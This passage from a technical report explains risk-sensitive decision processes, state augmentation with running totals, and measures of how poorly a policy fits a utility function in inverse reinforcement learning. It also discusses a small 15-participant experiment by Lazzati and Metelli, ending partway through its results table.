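Here Cₙ(s) is the sure amount that is as good as everything the player can still earn, and C₀ is zero. In the game, with β = 0.01, the certainty equivalent is €50 for the safe action and €43 for the gamble. Going back one more step, through the coin flip, gives €88 for the whole game.

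This convenience helps explain why exponential utility dominates the literature. Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied it in 1972, and *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) describes their work as the first in the field. Researchers still often use "risk-sensitive" to mean only exponential utility.

Only linear and exponential functions have the property in every problem. Suppose that adding a fixed sum c to every outcome never changes how someone ranks gambles. Then U(x) and U(x + c) represent the same preferences, so U(x + c) = aU(x) + b, where a and b may depend on c. Among continuous increasing functions, only linear and exponential ones satisfy this for every c. Economists use the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U″(x)/U′(x), to measure how strongly a person who holds x dislikes small risks. It is constant for linear utility, where it is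 zero, and for exponential utility, where it is β. For the square root it is 1/(2x), which falls as the player gets richer.

A casino game in Bäuerle and Rieder's paper makes the difference easy to see. A gambler plays several rounds and wins each with probability p, which is known. Before each round she chooses a stake, and she either doubles it or loses it. Suppose that p is 60%:

- With linear utility, she stakes everything she has in every round.
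- With square-root utility, she stakes about 38% of her money in every round, so a richer gambler bets more.
- With exponential utility and β = 0.01 per euro, she stakes about €20 in every round, however much she has. (Bäuerle and Rieder let her borrow in this case, so that she can always place the bet.)

For other utility functions, a program may still need the running total even if it stores the whole distribution of future rewards for each state instead of a single number. The player must choose one action in that state, and the best one may depend on what they have already earned. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes a proof that programs that store these distributions without the running total can't find the optimal policy for some objectives that reweight probabilities. For CVaR and other utility functions, the paper points to Bäuerle's work on adding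 the running total to the state. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) extends this approach to objectives that depend on the distribution of the total in other ways, by building a larger "lifted" decision process.

### What a player without a memory can lose

A Markovian policy must treat €0 and €100 alike. Under square-root utility, the best such policy is safe–safe. Its expected utility is 9.66, compared with 9.74 for safe–risky, and its certainty equivalent is about €1.64 lower. Randomising between safe–safe and risky–risky doesn't help, because risky–risky is worse.

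Lazzati and Metelli constructed an example with a much larger loss. Chance first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The player then chooses between 0.5 for sure and a gamble that pays 1 with probability q and nothing otherwise. The utilities of the possible totals depend on an adjustable number x:

U(0) = 0, U(0.5) = x − 0.1, U(1) = x, U(1.5) = x + 0.1, U(2) = 3.99.

They set q = x/3.99, which makes every Markovian policy equally good, with an expected utility of x. The best policy takes the sure 0.5 after 0 and gambles after 1. Its advantage is

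½(x − x²/3.99 − 0.1).

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the advantage as 0.5, which requires x − x²/3.99 = 1.1. No real x satisfies this equation, because the left side never exceeds 0.9975. The proof uses x ≈ 2.6, which gives an advantage of only about 0.403. The largest advantage is about 0.449, at x = 1.995, which makes q one half. The best policy then has an expected utility of 2.444, and every Markovian policy has 1.995.

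The proposition is still true, and a small change to the example fixes the proof. Lazzati and Metelli set the top of the utility scale equal to the number of time steps, which is four here. If we add a fifth step where nothing happens, U(2) can rise to 4.4. With x = 2.2 and q = ½, the gap is exactly 0.5.

The loss is large because this utility function rises steeply up to 0.5, is nearly flat between 0.5 and 1.5, and rises steeply again up to 2. After 0, the player therefore prefers the sure 0.5, and after 1 the player prefers the gamble, which offers the only chance of reaching 2. With x = 1.995, every Markovian policy is exactly as good as a sure total of 1, while the best policy is better than a sure total of 1.5. Smoothly curved functions like the square root produce much smaller losses in games of this kind.

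Markovian policies can take the time step into account. A stationary policy ignores the time step as well, and can do even worse. In another example by Lazzati and Metelli, the player chooses twice between 0.5 for sure and a one-in-three chance of 1. The utilities are 0.15 for a total of 0.5, 0.2 for 1, 1.8 for 1.5 and 2 for 2. Because 1.5 is nearly as good as 2 and far better than 1, the best plan is to take the sure 0.5 once and gamble once. A stationary policy can do this only by chance, so the best stationary policy randomises. Because of an arithmetic slip, the proof gives expected utilities of 0.3 for the best plan and about 0.21 for the best stationary policy. With the stated utilities they are 0.7 and about 0.48, so the best stationary policy is still worse.

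Because of these gaps, someone testing a utility function U who treats the value of the best Markovian policy as J*(U) will underestimate what the person could have achieved and make the person's choices look better than they are.

### Problems in which the utility function makes no difference

Lazzati and Metelli show (Proposition 3.2) that if every action leads to a known next state, all strictly increasing utility functions have the same optimal policies. Choices in such a problem can show whether someone found the largest total, but not that person's attitude to risk.

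The proposition requires fixed rewards. In Wu and Xu's model, an action can give a random reward even when the next state is certain, so the curvature of the utility function can again affect which policy is optimal.

Risk aversion can also stop affecting the optimal policy when the process runs for a very long time. Bäuerle and Rieder studied a decision-maker who faces costs forever and judges a policy by the certainty equivalent of the total cost, divided by the number of steps. They used the functions U(y) = y^γ with γ of at least one, which express aversion to risk when y is a cost. If the process keeps returning to the same states under every fixed policy, good and bad luck average out, and the risk-neutral optimal policy is optimal for all these functions. With exponential utility, however, the long-run optimal policy can depend on β.

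### How many totals there can be

Enlarging the state adds computation, because the program needs a value for every combination of time step, state and possible total. Often the added computation is small. If a player tosses a coin 20 times for €0 or €100 each time, there are more than a million possible histories but only 21 possible totals. If the possible prize is instead €1 on the first toss, €2 on the second, €4 on the third and so on, every history gives a different total. Lazzati and Metelli point out that, in general, the number of totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

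Wu and Xu keep the number down by rounding. They round each reward to the nearest point on a grid with spacing ε₀ and solve the backward calculation for the rounded problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are H steps, only about H/ε₀ totals remain. They proved that rounding changes the highest expected utility by at most

H × κ × ε₀,

where κ is the steepest slope of U. For example, consider ten steps that each pay up to €100, rounded to the nearest cent. There are at most 100,001 rounded totals. The steepest slope of U(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100) is 0.01 per euro, so the error is at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001, on a scale where utility never exceeds 1.

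The slope of the square root is unbounded near zero, so this bound does not apply to it. A cruder argument still works if the rewards are fixed. In the same example, rounding changes the total by at most 5 cents, which changes the square root by at most √0.05, or about 0.22. The error is that large only for totals near zero, and at €50 it is below 0.004.

Rounding is less safe for evaluating a policy that someone actually follows. Suppose a person gambles once they hold €100 but not before. With €99.60 they would take the safe option, but if we round to whole euros, the program calculates as if they held €100 and gambled. Wu and Xu give the extreme example of a policy that takes a good action when the total is a rational number and a bad one when it is irrational, so tiny changes in the total produce large changes in expected utility. They proved that the optimal policy avoids this problem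 because its expected utility never changes faster with the total than U does. We can therefore safely calculate J*(U) with a fine grid, but we should use exact totals for the person's own policy.

All of this assumes that we know the chances of moving between states. If a program has to estimate them from a simulator, the number of samples required for Wu and Xu's guarantee grows with the seventh power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies the samples by 128. The number of samples also grows with the square of κ, so steeper utility functions require more data.

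### Discounted totals

Many models give less weight to later rewards, using a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A reward has weight 1 at the first step, δ at the second, δ² at the third, and so on. Bäuerle and Rieder handle this by adding one more number to the state, the weight z of the current reward. At each step, the running total increases by z times the reward, and z is then multiplied by δ.

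Discounting removes part of the advantage of exponential utility. The player still needs no record of past earnings, but the best action can now depend on the date. The expression to minimise becomes the average of exp(−βzG), so the player's effective aversion to risk is βz, which falls over time. For example, suppose a player with β = 0.01 repeatedly chooses between €50 and the €120 gamble, and each reward counts half as much as the one before. The player takes the €50 at the first step but gambles at the second, because the effective aversion has fallen to 0.005, below the switching point of about 0.0057.

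Chung and Sobel gave a backward method for this case in 1987, and *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* notes that the policies it produces change over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) looks for the best stationary policy instead, which is simpler to follow but may have a lower expected utility.

Power functions such as the square root also allow a shortcut, because multiplying all amounts by the same number does not change how a player with such a function ranks gambles. The program can therefore store only y/z, the ratio of past earnings to the current weight, instead of both numbers.

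If the process never ends, we can stop the calculation after a large number of steps and bound the error. Bäuerle and Rieder calculate the optimal value twice, first assuming that later steps add nothing and then that each adds the maximum amount. The true value lies between the two results, which get closer as the calculation includes more steps.

This fails when utility jumps, for example when a player gets a bonus for reaching a target. Near the target, even a tiny later reward can matter. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, found an exact method for step-shaped utility functions. It keeps track of the gap, the amount that the player still needs, measured at the current value of money. Suppose that each step pays €0 or €1, that each euro counts half as much as the one before, and that the target is a total of €1.50:

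- The gap starts at 1.50. If the player receives €1, the remaining 0.50 doubles to 1, because each later euro is worth half as much.
- If the next step pays nothing, the gap doubles to 2, which the player can close only by receiving €1 at every later step.
- If the following step also pays nothing, the gap is 4. The player can no longer reach the target, and the program can stop keeping track.

With whole-number rewards, the gap can take only a limited number of values before the outcome is certain, so finite memory is enough even though the process never ends. When there are several targets, the gaps move apart so quickly that after a few steps at most one target is still undecided. Bertrand and colleagues used this to keep the memory proportional to the number of targets. If the utility function also slopes between its jumps, and the slope is bounded, their method finds a policy within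 any chosen margin of the optimum.

The method requires each reward to be weighted at 1/2, 1/3 or some other fraction of the form 1/n, with n a whole number, relative to the one before. This rules out ordinary interest rates, under which next year's money is worth only slightly less than this year's. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, so it depends on the size of the amounts and not just on how many digits they have. Adding one digit to every reward can make the calculation ten times longer or more.

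A much faster exact method probably does not exist. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof uses a list of numbers and a target. The player chooses whether to add the first number to the total, a coin flip determines whether the second is added, the player chooses again for the third, and so on. Utility is 1 if the total equals the target and 0 otherwise. The best expected utility is 1 only if the player can hit the target however the coin lands, and deciding whether they can is PSPACE-hard. The rewards grow to cancel the discounting, so the same argument applies to undiscounted totals.

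However, this utility function is not increasing, since a player who overshoots the target by €1 would rather have less money, so the proof does not show how hard the problem is for someone who always prefers more. The proof also relies on games with many stages and numbers with many digits. In a game with a few stages and round sums, the running total has only a few possible values, and a program can find the optimal policy exactly in a fraction of a second.

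## Measuring the non-compatibility between a policy and a utility

A player who always takes the safe €50 doesn't maximise the square root but comes close. The non-compatibility of a utility function U with a policy measures the shortfall:

non-compatibility = J*(U) − J(U, policy).

This is the expected utility that the person gives up by following their own policy, if U really is their utility function. It can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal for U. Dividing by the best value gives the relative non-compatibility, usually in percent:

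relative non-compatibility = [J*(U) − J(U, policy)] / J*(U).

The table gives both for the two-stage game.

| Policy | J, U(x) = √x | Loss | Relative loss | J, U(x) = x | Loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe–safe | 9.659 | 0.084 | 0.9% | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Safe–risky | 9.744 | 0 | 0% | 105 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Risky–safe | 8.862 | 0.881 | 9.0% | 105 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Risky–risky | 8.947 | 0.797 | 8.2% | 110 | 0 | 0% |

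The policy of always taking the €50 fits a square-root utility almost perfectly, but no policy in the game fits linear utility worse. Non-compatibility therefore measures how poorly a policy fits a particular utility function, not how rational the player is.

We can trace each loss to particular choices. At every point where the person chooses, we take the value of the best action and subtract the value of the person's action, assuming that they choose optimally from then on. Then

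non-compatibility = sum over choice points of (chance of reaching the point) × (loss from the action there),

where the chances are those under the person's own policy. With the square root, refusing the gamble after €100 costs 12.416 − 12.247 = 0.169. The player reaches that point half the time, which gives the 0.084 in the table. Gambling after €0 costs 7.071 − 5.477 = 1.594, and half of that is 0.797. Risky–safe makes both mistakes, and its loss is the sum of the two.

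### From a yes-or-no test to a degree

The measure comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which usually infers a person's reward function (what they are trying to achieve) rather than their attitude to risk. Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so in 2021 Metelli and colleagues proposed collecting all of them in a "feasible set" instead of picking one. Each reward function is either in the set or outside it.

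*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) replaces this yes-or-no test with a measure of degree. In its example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. One candidate reward function gives the cake 1, the muffin 0.99 and the soup 0. Another gives the cake 1 and the other two 0. Both make the cake the best choice, so neither is in the feasible set. But the non-compatibility, which is the gap between the muffin's reward and the cake's, is only 0.01 under the first function and 1 under the second.

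Lazzati and Metelli carried both ideas over to utility functions. The feasible set of a policy contains every utility function whose non-compatibility with it is zero. In the two-stage game, the feasible set of safe–safe consists of the increasing functions that satisfy

U(50) ≥ ½U(0) + ½U(120) and U(150) ≥ ½U(100) + ½U(220).

For the other three policies, one or both of these inequalities are reversed. The conditions depend only on the values of U at six amounts of money, so the curve can take any increasing path between them. The conditions also imply that any weighted average of two functions in the feasible set is in the set too.

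Utility functions that fail the yes-or-no test can differ greatly in how much the player loses by following the policy. With a power function, U(x) = x^γ, a smaller exponent γ means a more cautious player. Safe–safe is optimal for exponents up to about 0.14, safe–risky between there and about 0.79, and risky–risky above that. If a player always takes the €50 (safe–safe), the exponents 0.2, 0.5 and 1 all fail the test, but the loss in certainty equivalent is about €0.21 with an exponent of 0.2, €1.64 with 0.5 and €10 with 1.

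A small change in the policy can also greatly shrink the feasible set. In a proof by Lazzati and colleagues, a person faces one of many situations and chooses between two actions. The second action always pays nothing, and the first pays an unknown amount θ between −1 and 1, which is the same in every situation. If the person always takes the first action, the feasible set contains every θ from 0 to 1. If they take the second action in just one situation, only θ = 0 remains, because they would have to be indifferent between the two actions.

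Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations. The single deviation removes θ = 1 from the feasible set, but raises the non-compatibility of θ = 1 only from 0 to 0.001. Lazzati and colleagues used this example to prove that learning the feasible set can require observing the person in every situation, which is impossible when there are very many. The degree of non-compatibility takes far less data to estimate in the problems they studied, and it better describes someone who slipped once in a thousand choices.

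### Problems with scale

U and aU + b express the same preferences when a is positive, so a good measure of fit should give the same answer for both. Neither the absolute nor the relative form of non-compatibility does. If we replace √x with 100√x, the absolute loss of safe–safe rises from 0.084 to 8.4. The relative loss stays at 0.9%, but it changes if we add a constant. It falls to 0.4% with √x + 10. With √x − 10, the best value is negative, so the formula gives a meaningless −33%.

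Lazzati and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for rewards. They compare the difference between J* and J with the ratio J/J*, which equals one minus the relative non-compatibility, and conclude that neither is perfect. They prefer the difference because most research on reinforcement learning uses it and because it is easier to analyse.

Lazzati and Metelli set U(0) = 0 and fix the value of U at the top of the scale, which removes the freedom to choose a and b. If we set U(220) = 220 in the game, the square root becomes √(220x), and safe–safe loses 1.25, which we can compare with its loss of 10 under linear utility.

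However, the result now depends on the top of the scale. Lazzati and Metelli set it at the number of steps times the largest reward a step can pay, whether or not any policy can earn that much. If we write the game as four steps that could each pay up to €120, the top is €480, and the loss of safe–safe under the square-root utility becomes 1.85, even though the player's choices and preferences haven't changed.

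The relative form has a similar problem, because it depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Suppose everyone receives €1,000 for taking part, and we count it in the total. With linear utility, safe–safe still loses €10 on average, but this is now out of €1,110, so the relative loss is 0.9% instead of 9.1%.

A more serious weakness is that if we search through all utility functions for the one with the lowest non-compatibility, we can get a value close to zero for a plainly bad choice. Suppose a person can have €150 or €200, both for certain, and takes the €150. No strictly increasing utility function fits this choice. But if U(0) = 0, U(150) = 199.99 and U(200) = 200, the non-compatibility is 0.01, or 0.005% in relative terms, and we can make it as small as we like by flattening the function further between €150 and €200.

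Two other measures are unaffected by both multiplication and addition. They are not part of the reward compatibility framework, and this report's comparison of them is original.

One is the loss in certainty equivalent:

U⁻¹(J*(U)) − U⁻¹(J(U, policy)),

where U⁻¹ converts an expected utility back into the sure amount that has that utility. The other is the loss as a share of the range between the best and the worst policy:

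[J*(U) − J(U, policy)] / [J*(U) − lowest J(U, any policy)].

We can find the lowest value with the same backward calculation that gives J*(U), taking the minimum over actions instead of the maximum.

| Policy | Certainty-equivalent loss, √x | Share of range, √x | Certainty-equivalent loss, linear | Share of range, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe–safe | €1.64 | 9.6% | €10 | 100% |
| Safe–risky | €0 | 0% | €5 | 50% |
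| Risky–safe | €16.40 | 100% | €5 | 50% |
| Risky–risky | €14.89 | 90% | €0 | 0% |

Both measures give sensible results for the choice between €150 and €200. The certainty-equivalent loss is €50 for every strictly increasing utility function, however flat, and the share of the range is 100%.

The share of the range always lies between 0 and 100%, but it depends on options that nobody would choose. If we add an action that throws away all the player's money, the worst policy under the square root has an expected utility of zero. The share for safe–safe then falls from 9.6% to 0.9%, even though the player's choices haven't changed. The certainty-equivalent loss is still €1.64. The share is also undefined when all policies are equally good, since the range is then zero.

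The certainty-equivalent loss is better for comparing different utility functions because it is in euros, and everyone can judge whether €1.64 is a lot. However, it can make searching for a good fit harder. For a fixed policy, ordinary non-compatibility is a convex function of U, so its value for an average of two utility functions is never higher than the average of their two values. This makes it relatively easy for a program to search for a good fit, but converting to euros can destroy the convexity. One solution is to search with ordinary non-compatibility and report the result in euros, but the search should exclude functions that are nearly flat over much of the range.

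### What a low value leaves open

Non-compatibility doesn't count choices in situations that the person's policy never reaches. Suppose the player may leave with €200 before the coin toss. Under the square-root utility, leaving is much better than playing, so a player who leaves has a non-compatibility of zero. That player might say they would have chosen risky–safe after the toss, which is the worst policy in the original game. Their score would still be zero, because the chance of reaching those choices is zero.

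Rare situations similarly have very little effect on the measure. If the coin gave €0 only 1% of the time, gambling after €0 would lower expected utility by 0.016 instead of 0.797.

This is reasonable if we want to know how much the person loses in practice. It is less reasonable if we want to learn about their attitude to risk, since unusual situations may be the most informative. A questionnaire can collect an action for every situation, including those the person would never reach. To use all the answers, we can calculate the loss at each choice point separately, as if the problem started there. In the game with the €200 option, this would show that the player's plan after €0 costs them about €20 in certainty equivalent under the square-root utility.

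A low value also doesn't mean that the person's choices match the optimal policy for U. Suppose a player with linear utility chooses 100 times between €50 for sure and an even chance of €100.02 or nothing. The gamble is worth €50.01 on average, so the optimal policy is to gamble every time. A player who always takes the €50 departs from this policy at every choice, but loses only €1 of an expected €5,001, or 0.02%. They end with exactly €5,000, whereas the total under the optimal policy has a standard deviation of about €500.

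The reverse can also happen. Suppose that in one of the 100 rounds the gamble is worth €1,000 on average, and the player gambles in every round except that one. They agree with the optimal policy 99% of the time but lose about 16% of the best possible average. Counting matching actions and measuring lost utility are different tests, so it is useful to report both.

Two candidate reward functions with the same non-compatibility may lead to different actions. In the muffin example, Lazzati and colleagues also consider a reward function that gives the muffin 0.99, the soup 1 and the cake 0. Its non-compatibility is 0.01, the same as for the function that favours the cake. They regard this as correct, because eating a muffin reveals nothing about whether a person prefers cake or soup. But anyone using the result to choose between cake and soup for that person should be aware of this.

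### Choosing a threshold

Lazzati and colleagues turn the measure back into a test by choosing a threshold Δ and accepting every candidate whose non-compatibility is at most Δ. With Δ = 0 they accept only the feasible set, and raising Δ enlarges the accepted set. For the player who always takes the €50, this set contains power functions with exponents up to about 0.14 when Δ = 0. If we instead accept certainty-equivalent losses of up to €2, it contains those with exponents up to about 0.56, which includes the square root.

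The theory doesn't determine the right threshold. It depends on why we expect the person to fall short of the optimum, and how far.

One approach is to ask how much money the person could plausibly overlook. Few people can calculate certainty equivalents in their heads, so a person could easily miss a loss of €1.64 in a game worth about €95. A loss of €16.40 is harder to explain as an oversight.

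Another benchmark is a player who flips a coin to decide between the safe option and the gamble. Under square-root utility, this random player loses about €8.39 in certainty equivalent, much more than safe–safe and much less than risky–safe. Under linear utility, the random player loses €5, half as much as safe–safe. A threshold that the random player would pass is too generous, because people could pass it without paying any attention to the problem.

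Sometimes we know in advance roughly how large a person's mistakes are. For such cases, Lazzati and colleagues replace the assumption of an optimal person with an interval of expected losses, and they define non-compatibility as the distance between the actual loss and that interval. Suppose that we expect a player to lose between €2 and €6, and we test linear utility:

- Safe–risky loses €5, so its non-compatibility is zero.
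- Safe–safe loses €10, which is €4 too much.
- Risky–risky loses nothing, so it misses the interval by €2.

A utility function can thus fail this test because the person performs too well under it. If we are unsure about the interval, Lazzati and colleagues suggest raising the threshold. Estimation error is another reason to adjust the threshold. If our estimates may be off by ε, accepting only values up to Δ − ε avoids false acceptances, and accepting values up to Δ + ε avoids false rejections.

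When the same person faces several problems, we also have to combine the results. Lazzati and Metelli add up the non-compatibilities and compare the sum with Δ. For rewards, Lazzati and colleagues suggest requiring the largest value to stay below the threshold. A person who loses €3 in one problem and nothing in nine others has the same sum as a person who loses €0.30 in each of ten, but the largest value is €3 for the first person and €0.30 for the second. The sum is suitable if small errors are routine, while the maximum is better for finding a problem in which the utility function clearly fails.

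### Distance between utility functions

Non-compatibility compares a utility function with a policy. If we knew the person's true utility function, we could compare the two functions directly. Lazzati and Metelli do this with a distance that covers all policies:

distance(U, V) = maximum over policies of |J(U, policy) − J(V, policy)|.

A small distance is a much stronger condition than a low non-compatibility. Suppose V is the person's true utility function and they follow an optimal policy for it. If the distance between U and V is d, the non-compatibility of U with that policy is at most 2d, because switching from V to U can raise the best available value by at most d and lower the value of the person's policy by at most d.

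The converse is false. In the game, the logarithm ln(1 + x) and the exponential function 1 − exp(−x/100) both make safe–safe optimal, so both have a non-compatibility of zero with it. If we scale them to run from 0 at €0 to 220 at €220, safe–risky has an expected utility of about 182 under the logarithm and 143 under the exponential, so the distance between the two functions is about 39. The distance between the square root and linear utility on the same scale is only slightly larger, about 43, although those two functions make different policies optimal.

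Lazzati and Metelli prove that such pairs can be a problem for anyone imitating the person. In one problem they construct, two utility functions both fit the observed policy perfectly, yet another policy is almost optimal under one and loses at least 1 under the other. An imitator who picked the wrong function and settled for an almost optimal policy could do badly by the person's own standards. The effect is milder in the game, where a player who switches from safe–safe to safe–risky loses about €0.47 in certainty equivalent under the logarithm but €1.94 under the exponential.

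We can calculate non-compatibility from what the person did, but behaviour in a single problem isn't enough to calculate the distance. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find a reward function close to the true one by this distance, even if it knows the person's policy exactly. Their argument uses a policy that visits entirely different states from the person's. One reward function in the feasible set gives that policy the lowest possible value in their example, and another gives it the highest. The observed behaviour is the same in both cases, so any single estimate of the reward function can be wrong by half the difference between these two values.

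### Compatibility with a ranking of outcomes

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) use "compatibility" differently in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. They start with a person's ranking of complete histories, meaning everything that happens from the first step to the last. A utility function is compatible with the ranking if it gives one history at least as much utility as another exactly when the person likes it at least as much. This is a yes-or-no test, and one reversed pair is enough to fail it.

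The test doesn't reveal a player's attitude to risk, because x, √x and x² are all compatible with always preferring more money. Drago and colleagues note that such preferences show only which history is better, while a utility function must also specify by how much. Non-compatibility depends on those amounts because it compares averages over risky outcomes.

Their definition has an advantage when a person can't compare some histories. For example, a player might care about both money and the disappointment of losing a gamble, and be unable to rank €100 after a lost gamble against €50 taken safely. A single number per history can't represent this. Drago and colleagues therefore allow a utility with several components, in this case one for money and one for disappointment. One history ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. Finding the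 smallest number of components that represents a given ranking is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

### Indices from economics

Economists have faced a similar problem with consumers, whose purchases rarely fit any utility function perfectly. With enough data, a yes-or-no test rejects almost everyone. In the early 1970s Sydney Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how far purchases are from being consistent with a utility function.

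Suppose that on Monday apples cost €2 and bread costs €1, and a shopper spends €10 on four apples and two loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends €10 on two apples and four loaves. On each day, the shopper rejected the other day's basket even though it would have cost only €8. No utility function that increases with both goods is consistent with both choices.

Afriat's index is the largest fraction of each budget that we can count without finding such a contradiction. Here it is 0.8, because when we count only €8 of each budget, neither basket costs less than that. An index of 1 means the shopper is fully consistent, while 0.8 means they have wasted up to 20% of their money.

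Like the certainty-equivalent loss, Afriat's index is in terms of money, so the choice of scale for U can't affect it. But it tests whether any utility function would fit the choices, while non-compatibility tests one particular function. Afriat's index also doesn't require expected utility, so a person who divides money between risky investments can have a perfect score and still violate the independence condition.

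Echenique, Imai and Saito (2023), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, measure how far a person's choices are from expected utility. They consider people who divide a budget between assets that pay in different circumstances. Their measure is the smallest adjustment that makes expected utility fit the choices exactly, where the adjustment can be to the person's beliefs about the probabilities, the prices they perceive or their utility. The measure is zero when expected utility fits without any adjustment.

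We can adapt the version with beliefs to the two-stage game by keeping the utility function fixed. The square root fits safe–safe if the player thinks the chance of winning after €100 is at most 46.5% instead of 50%, which changes the odds by about 15%. With linear utility, the player would have to believe the chance is below about 41.7%, a 40% change in the odds. Someone with square-root utility would gamble after €0 only if they believed the chance was at least 64.5%, an 82% change in the odds.

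This measure ranks the mistakes in the same order as the certainty-equivalent loss, but it suggests a different explanation for them. A certainty-equivalent loss of €1.64 is money that the player gives up, while an adjustment of 15% is a misjudgement of the odds that would make the player's choices optimal. If we multiply every payment by 100, the loss under the square-root utility grows to €164, but the adjustment stays at 15%.

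Echenique, Imai and Saito applied their measure to three large experiments. Many participants made choices consistent with maximising some utility function but not with maximising expected utility.

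## A test with fifteen people: design, results and limits

Lazzati and Metelli tested the measure on 15 lab members. Each person described how they would play a five-step game for money and also answered questions about one-off gambles. The game answers give a policy for each person and the gamble answers give a utility function, so we can check whether the two are compatible.

### The game

The game has four levels, and the player starts at Medium. At each of the five steps the player chooses one of three actions, here called stay, climb and double:

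- Stay pays the normal amount for the level and keeps the player there.
- Climb pays nothing but has a one-in-three chance of moving the player up a level.
- Double pays twice the normal amount but has a one-in-five chance of moving the player down a level.

| Level | Stay | Climb | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Medium | €30 | €0 | €60 |
| High | €100 | €0 | €200 |
| Top | €500 | €0 | €1,000 |

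A player can't fall below Low or climb above Top. The participants knew all the payments and probabilities.

Staying at Medium for all five steps pays €150 for certain. Doubling on the last step adds no risk, because a fall no longer matters, and raises the certain total to €180. Anyone who wants more has to accept some risk.

The backward calculation described earlier gives the policy with the highest average return. On the first four steps, the player climbs from Medium and High and doubles at Top, except that at Medium on step four it is slightly better to double because so little time remains. On step five, the player doubles at every level. This policy earns about €797 on average, but the player has a 59% chance of ending with €200 or less. The high average comes from the 41% chance of at least €1,000. (Lazzati and Metelli do not report these figures, which follow from their payments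 and probabilities.)

### The questions

Lazzati and Metelli asked each participant which action they would take in 33 situations, each specifying the level, the step and the money earned so far. For example, they asked about Medium on step four with nine amounts, from €0 to €400, and about High on the same step with eight amounts, from €0 to €1,000.

The researchers assumed that everyone climbs at Low, since nothing else can lead to any money, and that everyone doubles on the last step. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they mean the data cannot show any mistakes participants might have made in those situations.

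For situations that were not among the 33, Lazzati and Metelli used the person's answer for the nearest amount of money at the same level and step. For example, a player who doubles twice at Medium without falling reaches step three with €120. The nearest amounts in the questionnaire were €60 and €200, so they used the person's answer for €60. The nearest amount is sometimes far off. A player can be at Top on step four with €1,000, but the questionnaire covered only €0 and €60 for that level and step.

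The participants only said what they would do, and Lazzati and Metelli mention no payments that depended on the answers. The participants were also an unusual group, lab members with enough background to follow a Markov decision process. Lazzati and Metelli call their experiments "proof-of-concept".

### Did past earnings matter?

Ten of the 15 participants changed their action in at least one situation when only the money they had earned so far differed, so their policies were not Markovian. Lazzati and Metelli took this as evidence for their model, because in earlier inverse reinforcement learning models past earnings have no effect on actions.

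The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody answered the same question twice. Of the 33 questions, 30 belonged to groups in which only the amount of money varied. Suppose a person ignores past earnings but gives a stray answer 3.6% of the time, or about once in the whole questionnaire. The chance that all 30 answers are free of strays is about one in three, so we would expect about ten of 15 such people to appear to care about their earnings. Participants who could compare their answers side by side may have been more consistent. But without repeated questions, we can't tell how many of the ten changed their action deliberately.

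It would also help to know the direction of the changes, because the total of ten includes people who changed in either direction. Under the logarithmic utility function ln(1 + x), a player at High on step four should double if they have earned €130 or less and climb if they have earned €200 or more. A player who does the opposite also has a non-Markovian policy, but one that suggests they become more cautious as they get richer.

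Lazzati and Metelli went on to test the linear, square root and square utility functions, and none of these can explain such changes. Under the square root, the best action in all 33 situations is the same as under linear utility, and it never depends on past earnings. Under the square, the best action differs only at Medium on step four, where it is to climb for every amount in the questionnaire. So if the ten participants did respond to their earnings, they must have had a utility function with a different shape or some other reason for changing their action.

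### Measuring utility with single choices

The fourth utility function was different for each participant. Lazzati and Metelli measured it with the standard gamble, the method described earlier. For a sure amount x, the participant states the probability p at which a gamble that pays €5,000 or nothing is exactly as good as x. If U(0) = 0 and U(5,000) = 1, then U(x) = p.

Each participant answered this question for eight amounts: €10, €30, €50, €100, €300, €500, €1,000 and €2,000. Lazzati and Metelli connected the answers with straight lines to obtain a complete utility function.

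A person with linear utility would say 2% for €100 and 40% for €2,000. A person with square-root utility would say about 14% and 63%. The lower percentages are hard to judge. If someone with linear utility says 5% instead of 2%, their fitted function gives €100 the utility that €250 should have. Such small errors affect the results a good deal, because most plays of the game end with a fairly small total.

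The method also relies on a €5,000 prize that nobody can win in the game. The most a player can earn is €3,000, by climbing twice in a row and then doubling three times without falling. The method estimates the utility of €3,000 by linear interpolation between the answer for €2,000 and the fixed value at €5,000.

### The scores

To score the policies, Lazzati and Metelli simulated each one 10,000 times and compared its expected utility with that of the optimal policy. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. The middle columns of the table give the resulting relative non-compatibilities in percent. The last two columns give a conversion explained below.

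| Participant | Linear | Square root | Square | Own utility | Square root, converted | Square, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 16 | 70 | 39 | 29 | 45 |
| 2 | 58 | 28 | 86 | 76 | 48 | 63 |
| 3 | 18 | 8 | 32 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | 19 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 33 | 16 | 41 | 28 | 29 | 23 |
| 7 | 25 | 11 | 44 | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| 8 | 62 | 30 | 91 | 34 | 51 | 70 |
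| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 56 | 25 | 88 | 2 | 44 | 65 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| 13 | 16 | 8 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 15 |
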